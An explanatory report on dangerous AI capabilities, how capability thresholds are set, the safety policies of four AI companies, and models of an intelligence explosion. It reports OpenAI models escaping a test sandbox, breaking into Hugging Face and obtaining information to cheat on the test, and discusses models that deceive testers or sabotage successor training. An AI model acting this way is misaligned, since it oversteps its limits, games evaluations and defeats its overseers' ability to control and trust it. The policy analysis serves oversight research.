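# AI capabilities to build successors, engineer biology and run very large projects: why they are dangerous and how thresholds are set

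## What makes a capability dangerous, and what a threshold is

A dangerous capability is something an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do that could cause or enable harm on a very large scale. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) puts that scale at tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and also counts political upheavals such as a war between states. A capability threshold is a level of capability, named in advance, at which a developer says it will need stronger safeguards.

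Building more capable AI, engineering biology and running very large physical projects each produce something that keeps acting after the task ends, which most work by AI systems does not. An AI system that can do AI research could train a model stronger than itself, which people would then put to work, perhaps on training the next one. An AI system that can engineer biology could produce an organism, which copies itself. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, describes a modest case that already exists. In work published in 2026, researchers used AI models of genomes to generate thousands of candidate bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), synthesised and tested nearly 300 of them, and recovered 16 viable ones. An AI system that can run very large projects could build and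 operate a chip factory by ordering the machines, scheduling the contractors and tuning the production lines until the chips work. The factory would then make chips for years.

Switching off the AI system that designed a virus does nothing to the virus. (The same persistence is what makes these capabilities valuable, of course. Nobody builds a chip factory to use it once.)

Researchers have given the three capabilities very unequal attention. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) singles out autonomous AI research, expert-level virology and sophisticated cyberattack, but not large projects. Older, more philosophical work comes closer to covering them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) defines "advanced capabilities" as outperforming the best humans at tasks that give significant power to whoever does them very well, such as engineering and scientific research. *AI Research Considerations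 for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes AI that outdoes the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals, and adds that such AI might build other AI systems that people could not stop. In AI this capable, the three capabilities are hard to separate, because a system good enough at engineering in general is also good at engineering AI.

### Capability, propensity and access

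A capability is what a model can do, while its propensity is what it tends to do. Access covers what the model or its user can reach, such as tools, accounts, money and laboratory equipment. Regulators usually call these affordances. A model that can direct laboratory robots poses little risk from that capability until it has access to robots, so the risk can change while the capability stays the same. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that the European Union's code of practice requires developers to consider capabilities, propensities and affordances as sources of risk.

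Even so, thresholds mostly name capabilities, because propensities are hard to test. To vouch for a model's propensities, a tester has to show that it behaves well across a very wide range of settings, including ones where it has a genuine opportunity to gain influence or avoid shutdown. Shevlane and colleagues expected this to be the hardest kind of evaluation to build. Their rule of thumb avoids the difficulty by assuming that someone will misuse the model or that it will pursue aims of its own. If its capabilities would then be enough for extreme harm, the rule treats the model as highly dangerous.

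AI can cause harm through misuse, where a person has the harmful aim and the model helps, or through its own actions, where the model takes harmful steps that nobody asked for. A model can pose one of these risks without the other. As an example of the second, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped an isolated test environment during an internal test of their hacking ability. They broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS treats the incident as a case of dangerous capability and misalignment (behaviour that the developers did not intend) occurring together.

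*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a definition of dangerous capabilities that also covers a system's mistakes. Shevlane and colleagues had excluded incompetence, reasoning that ordinary accuracy tests already deal with it. That seems reasonable for a chatbot, but less so for a system that runs a power grid, where a bad enough mistake could do as much damage as an attack.

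The route to harm that a developer fears also affects when it has to test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's account of current practice, notes that misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a serious concern only once a model is widely available, so testing close to release may be soon enough. A model that can act on its own or deceive its testers could cause harm before release, as could one valuable enough for a sophisticated adversary to steal.

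### From a threat model to a threshold

Whether a capability is dangerous depends on who has it and what they lack. CSIS pictures each actor on a ladder, with the harmful outcome behind a gate at some height. The actor's money, expertise, materials and staff are rungs already in place, and an AI system can add more. If it explains uranium enrichment to a person with no centrifuges or uranium, that person is hardly any closer to the gate, but a state with a civilian nuclear industry might get much closer.

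Evaluators begin with a threat model, a stated chain of steps by which a capability would lead to harm. They ask which step stops people today, usually called the bottleneck. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) took the US National Academies' 2018 list of bottlenecks in biology, which predated the recent advances in AI, and asked which AI developments might ease each one. Once evaluators know the bottleneck, they can describe the capability that would remove it, choose a measurable sign of that capability, and build a test. The result informs a decision about safeguards.

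The threshold is the point on this chain where the capability starts to matter. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) places it where access to a model would significantly increase an actor's ability to cause severe harm "relative to existing tools". Because the comparison is with existing tools, a threshold can move when other tools or society's defences improve, even if the model doesn't change.

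A capability threshold differs from a risk threshold, which states how probable and how severe a harm may be before it becomes unacceptable. People ultimately care about risk, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that capability is easier to evaluate, and accepts it as an imperfect proxy. A developer with a capability threshold may go ahead if its model is below the threshold, or if it is above but adequate safeguards are in place. Either kind of threshold must be specific to be useful, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a good criterion: several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on the same model.

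When the threat is misuse, the quantity to measure is uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the other means they have. Measuring it requires a control group, so some participants get the model and the rest get only the internet. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol. If one in five of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, that would mean a little over half of the group with the model did. A trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory found that access to mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether they completed a multi-stage task. A likely reason for the difference is that the first study tested whether people could write a protocol, while the trial required them to do the laboratory work, which is why it matters to pick the right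 bottleneck before designing the test.

### An invented example

Suppose a company releases a new generation of its model every 12 months, and its safety staff need 3 months to examine each one. All the numbers here are made up.

In the threat model, AI systems take over research engineering, and new generations of models arrive faster than the safety staff can examine them. Eventually a model goes into use with a harmful ability that nobody has looked for, and someone exploits it. Today, engineering labour limits the pace of research. The company has plenty of ideas for experiments, but each one takes a skilled engineer a week to carry out. An AI system that could carry out such an experiment from a written idea, without help, would remove that limit.

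A measurable sign is the share *p* of week-long experiments that the model completes correctly. If engineers need to do only the ones it fails, and if labour is all that holds the company back, then a generation takes 12 × (1 − *p*) months. At *p* = 75% that comes to 3 months, exactly what the safety staff need. Above 75% they fall behind, so 75% is the feared level. (Both assumptions flatter the model. Computing power would also run short, and engineers would have to find the failures before they could fix them. The real danger point is probably higher.)

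The test consists of 100 experiments from the company's past work, which it has kept out of the training data. It would be a mistake to wait for a score of 75%, because the score could be too low, or out of date, for at least three reasons:

- With 100 tasks and a score near one half, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points, so chance alone could hide about 10 points.
- Engineers who use the model every day may learn to get more out of it than the testers did. The company allows 10 points for this.
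- The company tests every three months, and scores have been rising by about 3 points a month. That is another 10 points, rounded up.

Subtracting all three from 75% gives 45%, the score at which the company has promised to act. The 30-point difference is the safety margin.

In March the model scores 38%. With every allowance added, it could reach 68% by the next test, so work continues. In June a new version scores 47%. The same calculation now gives 77%, so the company limits the experiments that models may run without an engineer's approval, tightens security around the model, and keeps each new generation out of internal use until the safety staff have finished their work on it.

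The June model is very likely far below 75%. The margin gives the company time, but it also means the company will sometimes bring in costly safeguards months before it needs them. A company that thinks the three worst cases are unlikely to coincide could choose a narrower margin. It should choose before it sees the score, because afterwards it will be strongly tempted to find reasons why 47% is fine.

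### Having a capability and lacking it

Testers mostly just need to get a model to do a task to show that it has the capability, but showing that it lacks the capability means arguing for the much larger claim that nobody with realistic means could get it to do the task.

Test results depend on elicitation, the effort to get a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools or training. A low score after weak elicitation is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that had been around for many months before researchers showed how much chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to write out its reasoning step by step) could improve its performance. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers keep versions of their models with fewer safety restrictions purely for testing, because a refusal can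 look like an inability, and a motivated user may find a way around it. Testers aim to match what the adversary they are worried about could realistically achieve, so how hard they should try depends on who that adversary is.

Small samples can also miss a capability. If a model fails 30 attempts out of 30, its true success rate could still be about 10%, since a model with that rate would fail all 30 roughly 4% of the time. At that rate, someone who made a thousand attempts would succeed about a hundred times. Studies with human participants have the same problem. Pannu and colleagues discuss two small studies from late 2023 and early 2024, which found no statistically significant improvement in planning when people playing attackers used a language model rather than a search engine. Yet experts with access to GPT-4 did score higher on all five measures of accuracy. Such a result is compatible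 with either no uplift or a fair amount of it.

Developers do still conclude that models lack dangerous capabilities, and the Frontier Model Forum describes the usual ways of arguing for it. The quickest is a comparison, which takes days. If the new model scores consistently below one that the developer has already judged safe, it is probably safe too. A bottleneck assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. Experts identify a step that the threat requires and that people cannot manage alone. If the model clearly cannot help with that step, it cannot enable them to carry out the threat. A model that does remove one bottleneck may leave others, so developers who find this either add safeguards as a precaution or test further. The most direct and by far the most expensive method is a threat simulation, in which people attempt a large part of a harmless stand-in for the whole scenario,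 with and without the model. These three arguments depend, respectively, on the earlier verdict being right, the experts having found the true bottleneck, and the stand-in resembling the real scenario.

### Where the method came from

Testing AI models was routine well before 2023, but the tests measured things like bias, truthfulness, toxic language and the copying of copyrighted text. Early that year, before the wider release of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, tested whether the models could spread and sustain themselves. In May, Shevlane and colleagues, 21 authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and nonprofits, argued for evaluations of this kind more generally. They listed nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI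 development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. They also proposed that developers test models regularly during training, and delay or pause a training run if the results are worrying enough.

Companies took up the idea within months. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, the successor to ARC Evals, dates the first corporate policy of this type to September 2023. Sixteen companies promised such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, and nine of those contained capability thresholds. The most common threat models in the policies are biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research. METR's list does not include running very large physical projects for any of the twelve.

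## The view that thresholds should be written down and tested

People who favour written thresholds want a developer to decide how it will handle a dangerous model before it has one. A company that has just finished an expensive model, with customers waiting and a rival about to release one, has strong reasons to conclude that the model is safe enough. If it had published the danger level and its planned response two years earlier, it would have to break its word publicly to carry on regardless. OpenAI gave a milder version of this argument in August 2026. It had published its framework in December 2023, well before its models approached the levels in it, to guide what the company would do when they did.

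A written threshold also gives outsiders something to check. Anthropic (2026) reports in its policy's version history that its review of its first year under the rules found one round of tests finished three days late and some tests run without basic elicitation such as chain-of-thought prompting. Without written rules, nobody could have identified these small lapses. Outsiders can also disagree with a company's verdict. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk from Anthropic's models that July was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed an early-warning threshold.

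Finally, thresholds tie safeguards to evidence, so a developer can skip them for weak models and focus on the models that need them. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, became the first model to trigger Anthropic's stricter protections, after evaluators found that it might help novices build biological weapons. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in an upcoming model called Astra. It then paused a significant number of related research workloads until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

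Legislators have also borrowed from these policies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes them as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

### What four companies have written

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing levels it had largely drawn up in 2023. OpenAI appears not to have published a rewritten version by late November, so the levels below are from April 2025.

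OpenAI has since changed its procedures. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law, and kept the Preparedness Framework as their foundation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use inside the company, and again before it goes to customers. OpenAI now also writes safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

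Google DeepMind's levels come from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Meta's come from its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, which predates the models Meta released in 2026.

In the table, ASL-3 is Anthropic's current set of stricter safeguards, which includes automatic filters for weapons-related requests, vetting for users who need an exemption, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and tighter security. SL2, SL3 and SL4 are levels on a five-level security scale from the research institute RAND. The scale runs from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states.

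| Company and level | Threshold, in short | Who gets the help | What the company measures | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI research** | | | | |
| Anthropic, automated R&D | AI that fully automates or dramatically accelerates the work of large, top-tier research teams | Anthropic's own research effort | Whether models could replace all its researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or whether progress has doubled with AI as a substantial cause | Logs of all critical AI development, ambitious security projects, alignment assessments, published risk reports with outside review |
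| OpenAI, High | The equivalent of a strong mid-career research engineer as assistant to every researcher | OpenAI's researchers | Gain over the same researchers in 2024 | Security controls at OpenAI's High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | Fully automated AI research | Nobody; the model does the research itself | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, kept up for months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
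| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI use that has substantially sped up AI progress | Google's AI developers | Rate of progress against historical rates | Security around SL3, and a safety case |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI that can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI | Nobody; the model replaces the team | Full automation at roughly comparable total cost | Security around SL4, and a safety case |
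| Meta | No threshold | | | |
| **Biology** | | | | |
| Anthropic, known weapons (CB-1) | Significant help to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Whether the help is significant | ASL-3 protections |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | AI that can stand in for the scarce experts whom novel weapons require | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Whether the team could finish the whole task without one of a few hundred leading specialists | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over more kinds of use, and advice to governments on early detection |
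| OpenAI, High | Meaningful help to create known threats | Novices with a basic relevant background | Gain over the tools of 2021 | Safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI, Critical | Help to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or a model that completes the whole engineering cycle through connected equipment | Experts, or nobody | Whether the model enables either outcome | Safeguards during development as well |
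| Google DeepMind, uplift | Uplift that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift in reference scenarios | Security around SL2, and a safety case |
| Meta, High and Critical | High: significant uplift towards a catastrophic scenario. Critical: the model would uniquely enable one | Low- to high-skilled actors, depending on the scenario | Whether the model enables the whole scenario | High: no release. Critical: a halt to development |

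### Measuring the automation of AI research

Models can meet Anthropic's AI research threshold in two ways. One is to be able to "fully substitute" for all of the company's research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times their cost. If those employees cost a billion dollars a year, models that did all of their work for five billion would meet the threshold, but models that did 95% of it would fall short at any price because the company would still need people for the rest.

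The other way to meet the threshold is through the pace of progress. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate, and automated research must plausibly be a substantial cause, as opposed to extra staff or chips. The new rate has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without such help.

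"Double" here means two years' progress in one. If a company normally uses three times as much computing power each year and its algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined gain is 9-fold a year. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. This takes far more than doubling what each researcher gets done, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same chips.

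Anthropic has had trouble with this definition. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. An April revision ruled that reading out, and a July revision settled a harder case. To use made-up numbers, suppose AI progress used to be ninefold a year, but other sources of progress have since disappeared, so that it would now be threefold without AI tools and is still ninefold with them. AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without it, because two years of threefold progress equal one year of ninefold progress. But this does not meet the threshold under the July version, because progress is no faster than it was before.

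Anthropic reasons that the threshold should catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that a steady pace of progress gives no particular reason to expect acceleration. That seems right if the threat is that progress becomes too fast for people to oversee. But it means a company could come to depend on AI for nearly all its research without crossing the threshold. Anthropic partly covers that case with a separate threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access to sabotage something important, such as the training of their successors.

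The word "expect" lets Anthropic declare the threshold met before any model has demonstrated the capability, which is an advantage over a test that can only look back. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company made such a declaration in November 2026. However, the current policy has no lower threshold. In 2025 Anthropic had a separate one for AI that could automate the work of an entry-level researcher. By February 2026 it was finding that level increasingly hard to rule out with confidence, and its assessments were more subjective than it liked. Anthropic allows that earlier and more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

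OpenAI kept two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High for self-improvement if it helps each researcher as much as hiring them a good engineer would. This threshold measures added labour and doesn't specify how much faster the company's models improve. A model reaches Critical if it can do the research itself. OpenAI gives two signs of this. One that might come early is an agent better than any human research scientist, and a later one is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

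Google DeepMind sets separate levels for how much AI has sped up research and for what AI could do alone, because one can happen without the other. Many modest tools might speed up every team without being able to replace any of them. A model that could replace a whole team might hardly change the pace if the company had no spare computing power for the extra experiments. Google DeepMind recommends tighter security for automation, presumably because a thief would gain more from a model that can do the research unaided.

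These levels differ more than their similar wording suggests. A company whose rate of progress tripled because of AI would be past Anthropic's level but, on speed alone, well short of OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI's threshold is the highest of the three and carries the heaviest consequence, a halt.

### Known weapons, novel weapons

The companies agree more closely about biology. Anthropic and OpenAI both set a lower threshold for AI that would help people with a basic technical background make weapons that already exist, and a higher one for AI that would help create new ones. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, suggests comparing it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A baseline fixed in the past keeps the release of one dangerously helpful model from making the next look harmless. If developers compared each model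 with everything on the market today, the second such model would add nothing.

Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" the actors Anthropic was worried about, and the new wording covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says the new version better tracks the threat it has in mind. There is a case for this, because the bottleneck is scarce expertise, and even significant help with other steps changes little. But the company also says that its models may give relevant actors significant uplift and do not meet the new threshold, though they might well have met the old one. A reader who distrusts the company could not tell from outside whether the new definition is better or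 only more convenient.

### No threshold for large physical projects

None of the four companies has set a threshold for running very large physical projects. Anthropic comes nearest, with a threshold for automated research in domains where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power, such as energy and robotics. For now it tests only AI research, which it considers easier to assess and better suited to what current systems do well. It adds that automated AI research could by itself make the other dangers develop very quickly. Even a test of energy research would cover work such as designing a better reactor, rather than getting forty reactors built and keeping them running.

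OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists "long-range autonomy" as a research category, meaning that the company is still working out threat models and tests for it. OpenAI sets thresholds only for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable, which helps to explain why long-range autonomy has none. A system that gradually took over building and running a country's power plants could fail two of these criteria, however severe the eventual outcome, because nobody has a standard test for the ability and the takeover would happen over years, with apparent chances to stop it along the way.

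### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

In the original version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as GovAI describes it, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The May 2025 version still allowed deployment only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the company had the required safeguards in place. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0, a complete rewrite that dropped the general promise to pause.

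Anthropic calls the difficulty a collective action problem. The overall risk depends on every developer, so if one pauses while the others go on, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to plan for. One column of its policy now lists what the company intends to do regardless of its rivals, and a second, more demanding column lists what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the second column, for example, a company at the AI research threshold should present a strong argument that even its own chief executive could not misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet these industry-wide standards on its own.

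Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model past the AI research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level are well protected, it will delay until its own protections match theirs. If several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is the situation people worry about most, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

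The person who led the rewrite defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that the old policy had given the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast" and that some of its requirements had distorted the company's safety work. The new policy added published roadmaps, regular risk reports and a move towards outside review. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the company can change the policy whenever it likes, so people have to trust it. He calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and says the rewrite broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions.

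The collective action argument is strong against a promise to stop indefinitely but much weaker against a promise to stop for a few weeks, which recent events suggest companies can manage. OpenAI paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in 2026. That November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed its next model's main training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called this a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which reproduces parts of his essay. A defender of the rewrite can point out that Anthropic slowed down anyway, but a critic can answer that it chose the length and conditions itself, after the fact, which a level named in advance was meant to prevent.

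Anthropic had also dropped other commitments before the pledge. In 2023 it promised to define each level of safeguards before its models reached the level below. It had abandoned this promise by the time it released Claude Opus 4, as Obsolete reported, on the ground that thresholds do not come in neat groups. In 2024 it extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing was crowding out better testing, and gave up a fixed safety margin that its methods could not support. Each change had a reasonable explanation, and some changes added commitments, such as the AI research threshold in 2024. Still, when a company can revise its own rules, the flaws it notices will mostly be those that hinder its work.

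Anthropic also applies the rules itself. Its chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The policy requires outside review only when a risk report covers a model past the AI research threshold and omits too much for a public reader to judge it. A trust that oversees the company can ask for more.

Vague wording causes trouble even when the capability can be measured in time. After the Hugging Face break-in, outside experts could not tell whether OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's definition includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who said that if the break-in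 did not count, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked. He could raise the question because the threshold was public, but its wording was not clear enough for him to answer it.

### Deriving a common floor

If competition stops companies from binding themselves, an obvious remedy is to bind them all to the same minimum. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues try to work out what that minimum should be. They want one that outsiders can audit now and a regulator could enforce later, with each company free to be stricter. At present, the companies' policies don't all cover the same risks. For example, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for hacking, while Anthropic postponed a decision on one in its earlier policy and then dropped the category in version 3.0.

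For misuse, the paper's common currency is expected harm. For each route *j* by which an attacker could cause damage,

E[H<sub>j</sub>] = N<sub>j</sub> × P<sub>j</sub> × h<sub>j</sub>

where N is the number of attempts per year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from a success. Anterola and colleagues calculate this with and without AI, take the difference, and add up the differences over all routes. They then multiply by an exposure factor for how the company releases the model. Public access through the company's servers counts as 1, access for vetted users as less, and release of the model itself for anyone to download and modify can count as more.

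As an invented example, suppose criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The harm is $100 million a year. With the model, they make 1,500 attempts and 3% succeed, so the harm rises to $225 million and the model adds $125 million. If vetting users cuts the exposure factor to 0.2, the model adds $25 million instead. A regulator could then set a limit on added harm, and two companies with quite different tests would both have to estimate how much harm their models add.

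When an attack has several stages that must all succeed, P is the product of their probabilities, so uncertainty about each stage compounds. With five stages, each somewhere between 50% and 80% likely, the chance of overall success ranges from 3% to 33%. The baseline is uncertain too. The paper estimates the yearly harm from cybercrime worldwide at $500 billion, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, whereas losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues describe their success rates, attack volumes and exposure factors as their own illustrative assumptions. They give no number for biology because the evidence is too limited to support one, so there the method mainly shows which evidence is missing.

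Anterola and colleagues treat automated AI research differently because the inputs to their equation can't be estimated for it. A hacking tool leads to harm through attacks that can be listed and roughly counted, but automated AI research has no particular victim or method. It could worsen many other risks at once, including concentration of power and the loss of human control over AI systems, and nobody can say how many attempts per year that involves or what each would cost. They therefore measure the pace of AI progress itself. An auditor would choose a measure of progress, establish the baseline trend, and check whether a new model breaks it. They argue that a floor of this kind already covers what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written.

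This is probably the most practical part of the proposal, since an auditor could apply it without access to a company's threat models. But unlike an expected-harm threshold, a threshold set at a doubling of the pace of progress doesn't show why the line belongs there. Whether that pace is dangerous depends on how quickly people can test and secure the resulting systems. Anthropic also asks what caused the increase, because the pace can rise just because a company has bought more chips. A common floor removes the pressure to undercut rivals only if companies face consequences for breaking it. The paper leaves those consequences to an oversight body with audit powers, which would first have to be created.

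## The view that automated AI research brings the other capabilities with it

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. People who hold a version of this view today regard AI research as the most important capability because they expect it to produce the others. They argue that if an AI system can build a better one, which builds a better one in turn (recursive self-improvement), a successor will eventually be good at biology and engineering even if the first system was not. On this view, a model that can't help anyone make a biological weapon is still dangerous if it can build a model that can.

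*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), is a prominent recent statement of the view. Its 22 authors include two of the best-known researchers in the field, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as AI progress so fast that years of advances happen in months or less. They argue only that preliminary evidence suggests one is possible.

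*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes Clark's May 2026 estimate of a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that puts the explosion itself in 2027. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei lists "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among five principles for legislation.

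### Whether skill at AI research carries over

Even if AI research speeds up enormously, its results still have to carry over to biology and engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark wrote with Marina Favaro in June 2026, predicts that systems able to automate AI research would have skills that transfer to the rest of science, and that robotics might quickly follow. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects AI that can replace human researchers to compress decades of technological development into years or months.

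Cunningham and colleagues object that the feedback loop depends on one ability, finding better algorithms, and could strengthen it without improving others much. An AI agent can change some training code, run it and soon see whether the result is better. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that progress in biology may depend on slower, noisier and more expensive feedback from the real world. The loop might then produce AI systems that keep getting better at AI research but remain mediocre at biology. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, with most of the gains in software, mathematics and other work that a computer can check.

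They also describe how a narrow acceleration could become a broad one. A system built to improve benchmark scores might discover algorithms that learn from very few examples and go on learning while in use. A shortage of biological data would then matter much less. So the claim that AI research brings the other capabilities with it depends heavily on whether automated researchers find something like this, and not only on how fast they work. (Laboratories and building sites impose delays of their own, however much the system knows.)

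If skill does carry over, the speed makes the danger worse. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one patient at a time.

### A model of the feedback loop

Better AI does more research, but the remaining ideas are harder to find. Whether AI progress would speed up or fade away depends on which effect is stronger, which can be worked out with a simple growth model from economics.

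Suppose AI systems do all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Let *A* be the quality of the software, measured so that doubling *A* lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Let *r* be the number of times *A* doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the research anyone has done so far. Then:

1. To double *A* again, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>. Each doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much new work as the one before.
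2. After each doubling, the same chips run twice as many researchers, so they get through the work twice as fast.
3. Dividing the work by the speed, each doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> / 2, or 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>, times as long as the last.

If *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes a little under 11, and progress keeps speeding up. If *r* = 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the last, so the second takes over 14 months and progress gradually slows. If *r* = 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time.

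If *r* stays above 1, the equations imply infinitely many doublings in a finite time. With *r* = 1.2, for example, all of them together take only about nine times as long as the first. This is physically impossible, and Chan and colleagues note that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Those limits may be far off. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes room for 6 to 16 successive tenfold gains in efficiency after AI takes over the research, which would take 6 to 16 years at the recent rate of progress.

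The model also leaves out an initial jump in the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that an AI agent uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way, while the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems, and OpenAI would have to stop serving customers to use all its chips for research. Many of the AI researchers would also duplicate each other's work. Still, even a company with *r* below 1 might see a burst of rapid progress before the slowdown set in.

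### Estimates of *r*

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third excludes a slowdown (*r* below 1). Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on data and assumptions shakier than most people realise.

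Other published work adds little independent support. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns. But Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* acknowledges that both papers draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. A 2024 survey of methods by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found it possible that returns are high enough for an explosion. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the survey's evidence as imperfect and mixed.

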